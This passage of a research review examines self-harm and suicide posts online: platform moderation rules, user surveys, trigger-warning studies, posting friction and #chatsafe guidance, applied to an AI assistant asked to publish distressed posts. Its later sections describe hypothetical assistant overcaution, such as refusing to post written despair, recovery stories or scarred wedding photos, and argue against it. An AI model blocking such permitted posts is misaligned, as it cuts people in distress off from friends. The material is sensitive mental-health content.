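Posting may still contribute to self-harm through the response it gets. In Brown and colleagues' interviews, 32 of the 59 participants said that pictures of their injuries drew more attention than their other pictures. This attention, like the extra comments on pictures of worse wounds, may reward the injury. Kruzan and colleagues cite a diary study in which people who told others about their self-injury felt more supported, but feeling supported made self-injury more likely the next day. This is only one study, and it does not mean that friends should withhold support.

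Written posts may not attract the same attention. *Psychosocial dynamics of suicidality and nonsuicidal self-injury* (Entwistle, Hoemann and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit forums for people with borderline personality disorder, a condition in which self-harm is common. Posts that disclosed recent self-injury received an average of 5.5 replies, compared with 7.6 for other posts.

Competition is another danger. Some of Brown and colleagues' participants compared their injuries with those in other people's pictures, and one felt "proud" when their own were worse. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* (Dyson, Hartling and colleagues, 2016), which covered 26 studies, most of them about discussion forums, found that members accepted people whose self-harm seemed to come from real problems and were suspicious of anyone who seemed to want attention. A newcomer might feel pressure to prove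 that their distress was serious.

The same review found that members of these groups felt understood, and that some who had come for support went on to give it, which made them feel useful. Some used a forum as an alternative to self-harm, or tried not to relapse because they did not want to let the others down. In one survey of 79 members of online self-harm groups, cited by Kruzan and colleagues, just over 40% said taking part had reduced their self-harm and 11% said it had led them to start. People who feel a group helps them are more likely to remain members and answer a survey about it, so the true balance may be less favourable.

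A public post also leaves a record. Kaminsky and colleagues retrieved suicidal tweets from 2016 to 2019 and scored the users' risk without asking for their consent, which Canadian research rules allow for public material. An employer or a classmate could find an old post in the same way. The person who wrote it can delete the post, but not any screenshots other people have taken. None of these studies measured how often such a record causes trouble later.

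### How often a post precedes an attempt

None of these studies gives the share of distressed posts that come before a suicide attempt, which an assistant's designer would want to know. Rodway, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *Online harms?*, examined official records on 544 people aged 10 to 19 who died by suicide in the UK between 2014 and 2016, and found that 57 of them (10%) had expressed suicidal thoughts or intentions online. The share of such posts that precede a death could be far smaller, because many people post about suicidal thoughts and survive. The 10% is itself probably too low, since the researchers counted a young person as not having posted if the records did not mention it.

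A post can contain suicide-related words without expressing suicidal intent. *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter* describes software that sorted 1.88 million tweets containing such words. The software classified 48% as flippant, such as complaints about a television programme, and 5.7% as showing possible suicidal intent.

People whose posts express suicidal thoughts are often at serious risk. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, researchers messaged 12,486 Chinese social media users whose comments a model identified as suicidal, and 1,403 gave usable answers. Of these, 39% had attempted suicide before, and half had a plan, though usually a vague one. Those who answered may differ from the large majority who did not.

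Someone who doesn't post may also be at risk. *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims* found that few of the boys who had died had posted online about suicidal thoughts or mental health, with only two known cases.

### The cost of publishing and the cost of refusing

If an assistant publishes a distressed post, the user may receive abuse or no reply, and either could be hard to bear in a crisis. The post may also stay online after the crisis has passed. If the assistant refuses, the user loses the chance of a quick reply from someone who cares, and may conclude that nobody wants to hear about the problem. The loss could be especially large for someone who has told nobody else. In the Chinese survey, 52% of respondents had not sought help from anyone.

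The assistant can answer the user itself, but its reply can't fully replace a friend's. Shimgekar and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write replies to posts in the Reddit forum. Psychologists on the team found that the replies often lacked emotional depth and attention to the person's circumstances. A current model may write better replies, but it still can't give the user the belonging among other people that many of Brown and colleagues' participants wanted.

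Publishing a post does not guarantee that a friend will see it and be able to help. Many of the young people on Instagram posted anonymously because they were hiding their self-injury from people they knew. This protected them from stigma, but it also meant that offers of help came from strangers, who could seldom do much. A post on a named account may reach a close friend within minutes, or it may go out while everyone who knows the user is asleep. Before publishing, an assistant could ask who the user hopes will read the post and whether that person is likely to see it.

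## Removing, hiding and blurring posts

A platform that finds a self-harm post can delete it, hide it from some users, stop recommending it or blur it. Platforms publish detailed rules about when they use each measure, but researchers know much less about how each one affects the person who posted, or whether it protects anyone else.

### Meta's current rule

Besides encouragement, instructions and graphic images, Meta removes images of people who have attempted or died by suicide, and posts that mock victims or survivors. It also removes photographs of tattoos or piercings shared in connection with self-injury, even if they show no self-injury, because it considers them triggering for vulnerable users.

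The sensitivity screen that Meta puts over healed scars also covers other non-graphic pictures of self-injury and photographs of assisted dying in a medical setting. Meta puts no screen over written admissions or hints of suicidal thoughts, but still limits them to adults and offers resources. A few kinds of post, such as jokes that dismiss the idea of suicide and stories that describe a suicide in some detail, are limited to adults but have no screen or resources.

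Meta added the limit to adults later. The rule's change log shows that Meta used to offer resources to people who wrote about self-injury and put a label or screen over healed cuts, without restricting either kind of post by age. In *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), the company announced new limits on what teenagers see.

The rule makes no exception for friends. If Meta applies it as written, a 15-year-old who posts about self-harm can't reach classmates, who may be the people most able to notice that something is wrong. Those classmates may also be the readers most at risk, which is a reasonable argument for the limit. But the rule doesn't require Meta to tell the 15-year-old that friends can't see the post, and someone who gets no replies may assume that nobody cared.

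### Suicide notes

Meta needs confirmation of a suicide or an attempt before it removes a note. That confirmation can come from a relative or legal representative, the police, a news report, a government agency, a charity, or a person who fills in one of Meta's contact forms. Until then, Meta presumably treats the note like any other written admission.

Meta does not say why it waits, but it leaves live video up because a friend may still be able to get help, and that reason applies to a note as well.

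There may also be a practical reason. An apology to an old friend, a poem and song lyrics can all look like a suicide note, so staff who removed everything that resembled one would take down many posts by people in no danger. Confirmation of an attempt resolves the doubt, but it comes too late to prevent the attempt.

### YouTube and X

YouTube's *Suicide, self-harm, and eating disorders policy* bans suicide notes and letters that lack "sufficient context" and, unlike Meta's rule, does not require reviewers to wait for news of an attempt. Reviewers could leave up a documentary that quotes a note but immediately remove a note that its author uploaded with no explanation. YouTube does not explain why its rule differs from Meta's. One possible reason is that many viewers of a YouTube channel are strangers to its owner, so a friend is less likely to see the note and act.

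YouTube tells its users not to be afraid to speak openly about mental health, and its list of banned content does not include personal accounts of distress. Reviewers can leave a borderline video alone, restrict it by age, add a panel of crisis resources or remove it. Detailed discussion of methods counts against a video, and an educational or artistic purpose counts in its favour.

YouTube usually warns a user the first time they break the policy. Later violations can lead to strikes, and YouTube may close a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. The policy sets out no separate procedure for someone who broke the rules during a crisis, so a person who uploads a suicide note could face the same penalties as someone who promotes suicide.

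X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* (March 2026) leaves up personal disclosures, including those of suicidal thoughts and ongoing self-harm. X responds by offering helplines and encouraging the person to seek professional help. It removes pictures or videos of self-harm shared without any context of recovery. It also removes some text-only posts, such as requests for encouragement to self-harm, remarks that someone's wounds are not severe enough, and claims that self-harm is a healthy way to cope.

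The ban on such claims could catch people in distress. Someone who writes that self-harm is the only thing getting them through the week is disclosing something personal, which X allows, but is also describing self-harm as a way of coping. A reviewer would have to decide which matters more. X can suspend an account or make it read-only after repeated violations, though users can appeal.

| Kind of post | Meta | YouTube | X |
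|---|---|---|---|
| Written despair or admission of self-harm | Limits it to adults and offers resources | Has no ban; may add a warning or crisis resources | Leaves it up and offers resources |
| Healed scars | Adds a screen and limits them to adults | Has no specific rule | Allows them in the context of recovery |
| Graphic images of self-harm | Removes them | Removes them, with possible exceptions such as documentaries | Removes them if they lack a context of recovery |
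| Suicide note | May remove it after confirmation of a suicide or attempt | Removes it if it lacks sufficient context | Has no specific rule |
| Instructions or encouragement | Removes them | Removes them | Removes them |

The companies disagree most about notes and scars. None of them bans a plain written statement of despair.

### How Instagram moved the line in 2019

The ban that Mosseri announced in February 2019 ended the exception for graphic images that users shared to admit to self-harm. Instagram also stopped showing milder images, such as healed scars, in search results, under hashtags and on its Explore page, where users find posts from accounts they do not follow, but followers could still see them. Instagram was still only considering sensitivity screens for these images.

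In October the company extended the ban to drawings, memes and scenes from films or comics if they were graphic, as Mosseri (2019) explained in *Taking More Steps To Keep The People Who Use Instagram Safe*. It also banned pictures that showed no self-harm but included materials or methods associated with it. Instagram would stop recommending accounts that shared such content.

These changes made the rule easier to apply, because moderators no longer had to guess what a user meant by a picture. They also extended it to more posts by people who meant no harm. Someone may draw an injury instead of photographing one to show their distress without exposing their own body, but since October 2019 Instagram has removed graphic drawings too.

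In his October announcement, Mosseri also argued for leaving other content up. Experts had told the company that a complete ban could add to the stigma around mental illness and make it harder for relatives and friends to notice a cry for help. Young people who had struggled with self-harm told Mosseri that the same image could help them one day and trigger them the next. If that is right, no rule based only on what an image shows can separate helpful images from harmful ones.

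Researchers at the University of Birmingham also argued against a blanket ban. They wrote in The Conversation as British ministers were pressing Instagram to act, and drew on their ongoing study of young people who self-harm. Participants described strangers who offered to talk, suggested ways to resist an urge, and congratulated one another on stopping. This support appeared under the same hashtags as the harmful material. When Instagram blocked searches for self-harm hashtags, a search for a self-harm support hashtag also returned nothing.

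The Birmingham researchers stressed that young people who search for this content are probably harming themselves already, so the content may not have started it. This is a fair objection to the claim that images cause people to take up self-harm, but a weaker argument for leaving the images up, since a person who already self-harms can still get worse. One of the study's participants thought the pictures could make someone's self-harm worse.

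### What users say about removal

Three years after the bans, a team at Swansea University asked users about them. Marchant, Lewis, Siddiqi and John published the results in August 2026 as *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*. They believe it is the first study of the 2019 changes from the point of view of people with a history of self-harm.

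The team ran an online survey between March and June 2022 and analysed 5,294 responses. They recruited through social media campaigns and a register of people willing to take part in self-harm research, and excluded anyone who had never seen self-harm material online. Of the respondents, 95% had a history of self-harm, 61% were 16 or 17, and fewer than 5% were men or boys. The team also interviewed 17 people through a messaging app. The survey used a convenience sample of people who were easy to reach and chose to answer, so its percentages do not apply to social media users in general, though the sample does represent many of the people whose posts the rules affect.

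Respondents split almost evenly on whether the restrictions made social media safer, with 49.8% saying yes. About 35% said the changes had affected what they saw, and 9.9% what they posted. The 9.9% figure is hard to interpret, because people who had never posted about self-harm had nothing to change. The youngest respondents were 12 to 14 when the rules changed, and may not remember well what Instagram was like before then.

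The survey then asked respondents about their own posts that a platform had "censored or removed", so the answers combine deletion with blurring.

| What the post contained | Share of respondents who had a post censored or removed | Of these, called it harmful or extremely harmful | Of these, called it helpful or extremely helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 1% |
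| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 3% |

The paper's abstract obscures the differences between these groups. It reports that about 90% of people who lost posts because of mental health or self-harm content found this harmful, but the detailed results show a much lower figure for posts about self-harm itself. A third of that group thought the decision was neither helpful nor harmful. Some of them may have understood why the platform acted, even if they disliked the decision.

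People can't leave out their scars the way they can avoid a subject. Participants in the focus groups that shaped the survey gave the example of school prom photographs that carried a warning because someone's scars were visible. A teenager who gets this warning on a party picture learns that the platform considers their body disturbing, so it is understandable that almost nobody found this helpful.

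More respondents reported losing posts about scars or recovery than posts about self-harm. This suggests that platforms often removed content their rules were meant to protect, though respondents were judging for themselves why a post had come down. A post that its author considered a recovery story might have included a graphic picture or details of a method. Platforms also don't always explain their decisions. Among the 11% of respondents who had an account suspended over self-harm content, only about a third said they were given a clear reason, and 76% called the suspension harmful.

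Removal also tended to be slow. About half of the people who had lost a post about self-harm said the platform acted within a day, and about a third said it took between two days and two weeks. Many followers would have seen the post by then, so removing it upset the author but spared relatively few viewers.

These figures describe how people felt about a decision that went against them. The Swansea team did not measure whether those people went on to harm themselves more, or stopped telling others how they were. The survey also could not show how many viewers a removal had protected. A decision that distresses one person might still be justified if it keeps a graphic image from hundreds of others, but that argument does little to justify removing pictures of healed scars and recovery stories, because the evidence that these harm viewers is much weaker.

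About 85% of respondents wanted the option to keep a post for themselves when a platform removed it from public view. Focus group participants who used their accounts as journals were sad to lose what they had written. Hiding such a post from everyone except its author would protect viewers just as well as deleting it.

### Why people click through a blur

A sensitivity screen leaves a post up and lets viewers decide whether to see it. It therefore protects only those who choose not to look, and they seem to be a minority. In the Swansea survey, more than 90% of respondents said they would be likely or very likely to click on a blurred post, and only 3% said they would be unlikely to.

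A warning that specifically mentioned self-harm would make 36% of respondents more likely to click and 35% less likely. The abstract makes such warnings look more effective, reporting that 64% were "very likely" to click past a general warning and 15% past one about self-harm. But these figures come from different questions, and the 15% are the people who said a self-harm warning would make them *much more* likely to click. Most respondents (89%) also thought that a blur or warning could draw attention to the person who had posted.

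People do not always behave as they predict, but experiments have had similar results. Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi (2024), in *To look or not to look*, tested how people respond to a series of covered images, because earlier studies had offered them only one. *A nervous wait* (2023) reports on a study from the same research programme, in which 263 American adults spent five minutes with an imitation Instagram feed. Screens covered the distressing pictures, and participants could uncover each one or move on. On average, they uncovered 71% of the covered pictures they reached. About half uncovered every one, and only 5% uncovered none.

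Participants were more anxious after the five minutes than before. The pictures or the screens could have caused this, so the researchers ran two more experiments. In one, participants saw screens they could not open, and their anxiety still rose. In the other, some participants saw each distressing picture after a screen and others saw it without one. The screens did not weaken people's reactions to the pictures.

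This fits with research on trigger warnings, which are notices that upsetting material is coming. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the existing experiments and found that warnings made no difference to how upset people felt by the material, but made them more uneasy while they waited for it. Warnings either had no effect on whether people looked at the material or, in certain circumstances, made them more likely to look.

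Life in Mind, an Australian website that summarised an earlier version of the analysis, gives figures for 12 research reports. After viewing, distress differed by 0.02 standard deviations between people who had seen a warning and people who had not, which is practically nothing. Before viewing, those who had seen a warning were more uneasy by 0.43 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.77), so the average person among them was more uneasy than about two-thirds of those who had not seen one. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small or quite large.

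Outside the laboratory, Bridgland's team asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a trigger warning viewed the content anyway, according to Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025). That figure seems to include people who looked only some of the time. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that about 11% consistently avoided the material and more than a third always looked. Over half of participants gave curiosity as their main reason for looking. Only about half of the 261 saw any warnings that week, and most of the warnings concerned violence, injury or sexual content, so the study provides little evidence about self-harm posts.

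The most worrying finding is that diary participants with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression were no more likely than others to avoid what the warnings covered, even though the screens are supposed to help them. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, an earlier study of Instagram's screens, likewise found that they did not deter vulnerable users. Much of this research comes from one group at Flinders University, and other researchers have yet to test whether the results hold for images of self-harm.

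Screens still have some use. In the imitation feed, participants left 29% of the distressing pictures covered, and an ordinary feed would have shown them all of these. One person the Swansea team interviewed described scrolling past triggering posts to avoid a setback. A screen gives such a person a choice, even if most people in the same position choose to look.

Better wording on the warning might make it easier to decide whether to look. Interviewees in the Swansea study said that a warning has to mention self-harm or suicide to be useful. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) found that a short description of the picture did not make either the screen or the picture more distressing. Most people still uncovered the picture. A description may therefore help the few who want to avoid a particular subject, without changing what most people do.

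Meta's limit to adults works differently because it gives teenagers nothing to click. It fails if a teenager has given a false age, and one Swansea interviewee had joined Instagram at 11, before reaching the minimum age. The survey predates Meta's announcement of its 2024 limits for teenagers, so it provides no evidence about how well they work.

### Evading the rules

People can also avoid a ban by replacing ordinary terms for self-harm with coded ones that moderation software does not recognise, as Moghimi, Keller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Analyzing tweets before and after Meta's graphic self-harm imagery ban*. The paper cites a report that one coded hashtag on Twitter grew from about 4,000 tweets to nearly 39,000 in less than a year, despite the platform's rules. Researchers had studied coded language on Instagram by 2016, so the 2019 bans did not create the practice.

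An interviewee in the Swansea study explained that when someone deliberately misspells "suicide", moderators do not review the post, but anyone can still see it. The people best placed to help, such as a parent or friend, may not know the code and so miss what the person is saying, while people who follow self-harm accounts will understand it immediately. If a platform offers helplines when it detects certain words, someone who avoids those words may never see the offer.

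Some interviewees thought the restrictions had worked reasonably well. One said self-harm content was now hard to find, although another thought it had become easier to find. Both could be right about their own feeds. A ban may keep people from coming across this material by chance but have little effect on those who know where to search.

Moghimi and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether the ban of February 2019 had changed how people discussed self-harm elsewhere. They read 3,846 tweets from roughly 16 weeks on either side of the ban. It did not apply to Twitter, so their results can't show whether it reduced harmful images on Instagram. They were testing whether one company's rules indirectly influence what people feel able to say on another company's service.

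Tweets about personal experience fell from 30% of the sample before the ban to 20% after it, while statements of opinion rose from 24% to 33%. Tweets that favoured self-harm stayed at about 3%. Requests for advice rose from 28 tweets to 92. Moghimi and colleagues suggest that users may have become more cautious about how they discussed self-harm because they feared a platform would flag or hide their posts.

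If the ban made people less willing to describe their own experiences, that would be a serious harm. The study is only weak evidence that it did. Molly Russell's death was a public issue in Britain at the time, and a burst of news coverage would produce more opinions, and so a smaller share of personal stories, even if no one became more cautious. The researchers had no comparison group to separate the two explanations. They also searched for formal terms such as "self-harm", which would miss most coded posts and many ordinary ones. About 8% of the tweets they found used the term to describe Brexit.

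### When an assistant refuses to publish

An assistant that refuses to publish a post that expresses distress has in effect removed it in advance. This protects followers better than a platform that takes two weeks to act, because none of them have to see the post. But if a platform deletes a post after a day, somebody could have answered it in that time, whereas after a refusal nobody except the user knows the post was written.

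X lets people challenge a decision, and YouTube emails them when it removes a video. A user whose assistant refuses a request in a private conversation usually has no such procedure and can only argue with the assistant. Mistaken refusals are also harder for the company to discover. The Swansea team could ask thousands of people about posts they had lost, because those people knew that a platform had acted under a published rule. A user whose assistant declines to post a recovery story may assume that such posts are forbidden.

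Platform rules give an assistant's designer a rough guide to when refusal makes sense. Meta, YouTube and X all remove instructions for self-harm, encouragement of it, and most graphic images of it. If the assistant declines to publish these, the user loses little, since the platform would probably remove the post anyway and might penalize the account. A suspension could cut someone in crisis off from friends. But an assistant that refused to publish a written statement of despair would be stricter than all three companies, and their experience provides no evidence that the extra strictness helps.

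Suicide notes are harder to handle. Meta waits for confirmation of an attempt before removing one, but an assistant reads the note while the user can still reply. By Meta's reasoning, this is when another person's attention matters most. Quietly declining to post the note would be a poor response, since it would keep the note from reaching a friend and the user might then end the conversation. Posting it and moving on to the next task would be just as bad, because the assistant can't know whether anyone will read it in time.

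The most harmful mistakes may involve posts that need no intervention. A filter that looked only for words such as "self-harm" would block a message celebrating a year without it. One that looked for injuries might block a wedding photograph because the bride has old scars on her arm. Most people who had posts like these removed called the experience harmful, and an assistant that blocked them would be making the same judgment in what the user thought was a private conversation. Unless something else in the conversation is worrying, the assistant should publish such posts like any other.

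When the assistant does decline, it can at least leave the draft with the user and explain which part is the problem. This would suit the 85% who wanted to keep posts that a platform had hidden, and it takes almost no effort. An explanation may also make the user less likely to evade the refusal by rewording the message. A user told only that the assistant rejected a mention of self-harm may replace it with a vague line about being tired, which the assistant will publish and their friends will scroll past. A user who knows the problem was one detail about a method can remove it and still say clearly that they need help.

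The assistant could also offer to put a content warning at the top. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Perceptions of Trigger Warning and Content Warning*, interviewed 15 American social media users, who generally liked warnings but were often unsure whether or how to add them to their own posts. An assistant could easily help with that, and some followers would appreciate it. But many people look despite a warning, so adding one doesn't justify publishing a graphic image or a description of a method that the assistant would otherwise have left out.

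## Prompts, delays and help with wording before publication

Instead of publishing a distressed post at once or refusing to, an assistant can help the user reword it or add friction, meaning a prompt, delay or extra step that slows posting without forbidding it. Twitter tested one kind of friction on a very large scale, but only for insults. For posts about self-harm, there is detailed advice but much weaker evidence.

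### Forms of friction

The lightest intervention is an "are you sure" prompt. Before posting, the assistant shows the user the draft with a question, and the user confirms, edits or cancels. Many assistants already ask for approval before sending a message, so only the question would be new. Asking "Who do you hope will see this?" might lead the user to consider what the post is for, whereas "Do you want to post this?" is easy to answer without thinking.

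A waiting period is a stronger intervention than a prompt. The assistant saves the draft, tells the user when it will return to it, and publishes it then if the user still wants to. The argument for waiting is that strong emotions pass. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) cites research in which Facebook users regretted posts they had written in a highly emotional state. But waiting also delays any reply. O'Dea and colleagues found that people often reply to suicidal tweets within minutes, so even an hour's delay could leave someone alone when a friend would have answered.

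The assistant can also suggest a smaller audience, such as a list of close friends or a private message to one person. This spares strangers from seeing the post, but a private message works only if the recipient is awake and looks at their phone. The assistant could ask the user to name a second person in case the first does not answer.

A private draft has no audience, so it suits someone who wants a record of how they feel. Most people in the Swansea survey wanted to keep removed posts privately. The assistant must make it clear that nothing has been posted, or the user may wait for replies to a post nobody else can see.

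Finally, the user can put a warning at the top of the post. Focus group participants in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* suggested that platforms let people write their own specific warnings. A warning protects only the few readers who heed it, and it could lead a friend who would have helped to skip the post.

### Twitter's trial of a prompt before insults

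Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico ran their experiment on Twitter for six weeks from late February 2021. It covered 219,052 people who had written at least one reply in English that the company's software rated as offensive. Twitter randomly assigned half of them to see a prompt and half to post as usual.

When someone in the prompted group clicked "Reply", Twitter showed them their text in a box and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send the reply unchanged, edit it or delete it, and nobody else could see it until they decided. Twitter showed each person at most two prompts a day. The software made few obvious mistakes. Before the trial, Katsaros and colleagues had people label 1,929 replies that would have triggered the prompt, and for 95% of them, a majority of labellers called the reply toxic.

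Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the average of 6.20 in the other group. The prompt did not significantly change the total number of replies, so it did not seem to stop people from taking part in conversations.

People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 edited replies with the originals and judged 37 less offensive. Another 60 were just as offensive, including 23 with no real change and 18 in which the writer had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks. Three were worse. So about five in six prompts led to a reply at least as offensive as the first version.

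The prompt may also have changed what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people went on to write a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. But people were most likely to edit or cancel the first time they saw the prompt, and increasingly ignored it after that. Katsaros and colleagues suggest changing the prompt's wording or design from time to time.

They had also expected that people who paused would regret less and so delete fewer tweets afterwards, but deletions stayed at about 18 per person. Pausing may still affect regret, but the average person in the prompted group wrote only about two replies that could trigger the prompt, and a small change would be hard to see among 18 deletions.

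The trial was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that a prompt can slightly reduce insults. All three researchers worked for Twitter, which also paid for the study.

### Why the result may not hold for despair

None of the studies described here tested a prompt like this on people about to post about self-harm. The Twitter result can't substitute for such a test, partly because Twitter wanted fewer of the posts that triggered its prompt. Little is lost when someone cancels an insult, but a person who cancels a message saying they can't cope may tell nobody. In a trial that counted only posts, that would look like a success. A useful trial would need to measure whether someone who could help got in touch, and how the person was a few days later.

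Someone who has just admitted to feeling suicidal could read a prompt as a sign that they have said something shameful, whereas someone who has just insulted a stranger probably knows why it has appeared. In the Swansea survey, 79% of respondents thought that platforms' restrictions on self-harm content could make someone feel bad or isolated. A prompt is much milder than a removal, but a person who feels suicidal may not notice the difference. Katsaros and colleagues did not ask their participants how the prompt made them feel.

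Prompts might also lead people in distress to disguise their wording, as some already do to get past platforms' filters. Some people responded to the prompt by disguising the swear word they thought had triggered it.

A person who self-harms may post about it every week for months, and by the fifth identical prompt they will probably click through without reading it. Mistaken prompts would speed this up, and they would be common if the software looked only for certain words.

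### The #chatsafe guidelines

The most detailed advice on what to consider before posting comes from #chatsafe, a set of guidelines for people aged 12 to 25. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health centre, published the first edition in 2018. Meta includes #chatsafe material in its Help Centre, according to Orygen's *A world-first program tackling youth suicide*.

Both editions used the Delphi method, in which panels rate a list of statements, see how everyone answered, and rate the disputed ones again. Robinson, Hill and colleagues (2018) describe the first edition in *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely*. They drew up 284 statements from published research and existing advice, asked panels of 43 professionals and 27 young people to rate them, and kept about 170 that at least 80% of each panel considered essential or important.

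*#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) added guidance on self-harm, which the first edition did not cover. It drew on new panels of 29 professionals and 74 young people, 82% of whom had their own experience of self-harm or suicide. The panels rated 454 statements and accepted 191. They disagreed most about whether people should post about self-harm and scars at all. The professionals were more inclined to advise against it, while the young people preferred to make the person posting responsible for adding warnings and checking the comments.

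This method shows what informed people agree on, which may differ from what works. Of the 74 young people, 31 dropped out and had no say in the final round. The researchers say that consensus is useful where stronger evidence is hard to get, and that the resulting advice must then be tested.

The second edition of *#chatsafe* (Thorn, McKay and colleagues, 2023) suggests that before sharing their own experience, people ask themselves why they are posting, whether a post is the best way to get what they want, whether they need help and from whom, who will see the post, and how they will look after themselves afterwards. It suggests that anyone who feels overwhelmed wait until the crisis has passed before posting publicly. It advises people who are struggling or can't keep themselves safe to send a private message to someone they trust and make it clear that they need help.

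Thorn and colleagues put an asterisk beside advice that both panels accepted. The advice about private messages and clear requests for help has an asterisk, but the suggestion to wait and the list of questions do not. An assistant's designer therefore has somewhat better support for helping a user reach a friend than for making the user wait. The panels did not endorse warnings, but Thorn and colleagues mention them as an option because people use them so often.

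Some of the advice is hard to follow in a crisis. Both panels agreed that people who can't monitor the comments on a post should turn them off. This would protect them from the abuse that many of Brown and colleagues' participants described. But a person in crisis often can't monitor comments, and turning them off also prevents kind replies. An assistant that suggested turning off comments would need to check that friends could still reach the person another way.

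### What the evaluations measured

Researchers have tested #chatsafe mainly as a series of social media posts that explain the guidelines. For *Can a social media intervention improve online communication about suicide?*, La Sala, Teh and colleagues (2021) sent young Australians one such post a week for 12 weeks. Of the 514 people who completed the first survey, the analysis included the 189 who completed all three. Their average age was 18.

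Much of the survey was about helping other people. Participants' median rating of their own ability to help someone suicidal rose from 74 to 81 out of 100, and was still 81 four weeks later. Among those who had posted about suicide, the share who checked their posts for unsafe content rose from 49% to 82%. Of those who rated the lesson on pausing before posting, 89% said it made them feel good.

The share of participants who had "never" created, shared or liked a post about suicide in the past month rose from 20% before the lessons to 39% at the last survey. La Sala and colleagues count this as an improvement. It may be one if people stopped sharing graphic material, but not if they stopped telling friends that they felt suicidal. The question combined creating, sharing and liking, so the answers can't show which of these changes happened.

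*Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response* describes a similar study of 266 young people who knew of a suicide or an attempt in the past two years. After six weekly posts, they too reported being more willing to help others and more confident communicating about suicide online. One of the posts taught them to use content warnings, which the panels for the second edition later declined to endorse.

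Neither study had a comparison group, which was needed to separate the effect of the lessons from other influences. Between the first and second surveys, the share of participants who had recently seen graphic descriptions of suicide online rose from 20% to 56% in the first study and fell from 29% to 18% in the other. The lessons are unlikely to have caused both changes. Something else, such as a widely shared death, can evidently change these answers a lot in a few months. People who dislike the lessons are also more likely to drop out, which makes the remaining participants look more enthusiastic.

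In *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model*, La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues (2026) evaluated day-long workshops in which young people learned the guidelines and designed new posts about them. The 87 who answered surveys before and after the workshops became more confident about communicating safely. As in the earlier studies, the researchers relied on self-reports and did not examine what participants went on to post.

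A randomised trial should give a better answer. Robinson (2023) reported that recruitment in Australia had begun in November 2022 and expected the trial to end by June 2024. In October 2026, La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues wrote that the results were still being prepared for publication. Tundra Space's *Testing the Impact of #ChatsafeNL in a Randomized Controlled Trial* describes a Dutch trial that planned to recruit 400 people from April 2024. Even good results would apply to lessons that people receive over several weeks, usually when they are calm, and would not show whether a question from an assistant at the moment of posting helps.

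### Do messages about getting help affect readers?

Thorn and colleagues advise people who share their own stories to emphasise help, hope and recovery. An assistant could easily suggest a sentence that does this, but it might not help readers.

Ferrar, Winstone and colleagues, in *Investigating the Impact of Lived Experience Stories on Self-Harm*, tested this with 238 people in the UK who had harmed themselves in the past year. Everyone read the same three personal stories, except for one part, which had three versions assigned at random. In one version, the writers described things they had done to help themselves. In another, they described turning to friends, family or professionals. The third was hopeful but mentioned no help of any kind.

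Stories about getting help did not make readers more likely to say they would seek it. Readers of the version that mentioned no help had the highest average help-seeking score, at 42.8 compared with 39.0 in each of the other groups, though no two groups clearly differed. Which version people read also made no clear difference to whether they expected to harm themselves again.

Readers of the self-help version did score lower on negative feelings than readers of the version without help, by 4.0 points on a scale from 10 to 50 (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.7). The true difference could be very small. Ferrar and colleagues did not measure mood before people read the stories, so they can't say whether the self-help version cheered people up or merely upset them less.

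Readers' comments may explain why the messages did so little. Some had tried the same methods without success. Others had no supportive family or friends, and felt lonelier after reading about people who did. A few thought their own self-harm was not bad enough to deserve help. Readers of the self-help version were the most likely to call the stories sanitised or inauthentic, even though the researchers had included stories from forums and blogs as well as the more polished ones that charities publish.

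All three stories described past self-harm with some hope, so the experiment does not show how people react to a post written during a crisis. It does suggest that an assistant can't make a post helpful to readers just by adding a line about seeking support. If the user mentions something that got them through a bad night, it may be worth including, but a coping tip that is invented or taken from someone else probably isn't.

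### Rewriting a cry for help

Suppose a user types "cant do this anymore, so tired of pretending" and asks the assistant to tidy it up before posting. The assistant might produce "It's been a tough few months, so I'm taking some time for myself." This version is calmer and less likely to upset a stranger, but it is also much less likely to prompt a friend to call.

This is a serious objection to letting an assistant edit distressed posts. Friends know how a person usually writes, and may notice missing punctuation or an unusually blunt sentence before they think about what it means. Polishing removes these signs. It can also add claims the user never made. The user in the example did not say they were taking time for themselves, and a friend who believes it may leave them alone.

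The #chatsafe advice could make this worse if an assistant applied it without checking whether the user is still in crisis. The advice to write about hope and recovery is meant for posts about a crisis that has passed. For someone still in crisis, Thorn and colleagues advise asking clearly for help. An assistant that rewrote that person's post to emphasize hope and recovery would turn a request for help into reassurance.

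The best reply to the objection is that the assistant can change very little, leaving the spelling and tone alone, and show each edit beside the original words for the user to accept or reject. Two edits seem worth suggesting, which are removing details of a method and adding a plain request if the user wants to make one. An edited post such as "cant do this anymore, so tired of pretending. can someone ring me tonight?" is still in the user's voice, and it strengthens the signal by giving friends something to do.

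Detail about danger needs more care than detail about method. Thorn and colleagues advise people to leave plans out of public posts, including the time and place. But a friend who receives a private message may need to know that the danger is immediate. An assistant that removed every mention of a plan from both public posts and private messages could leave the friend thinking that the conversation can wait.

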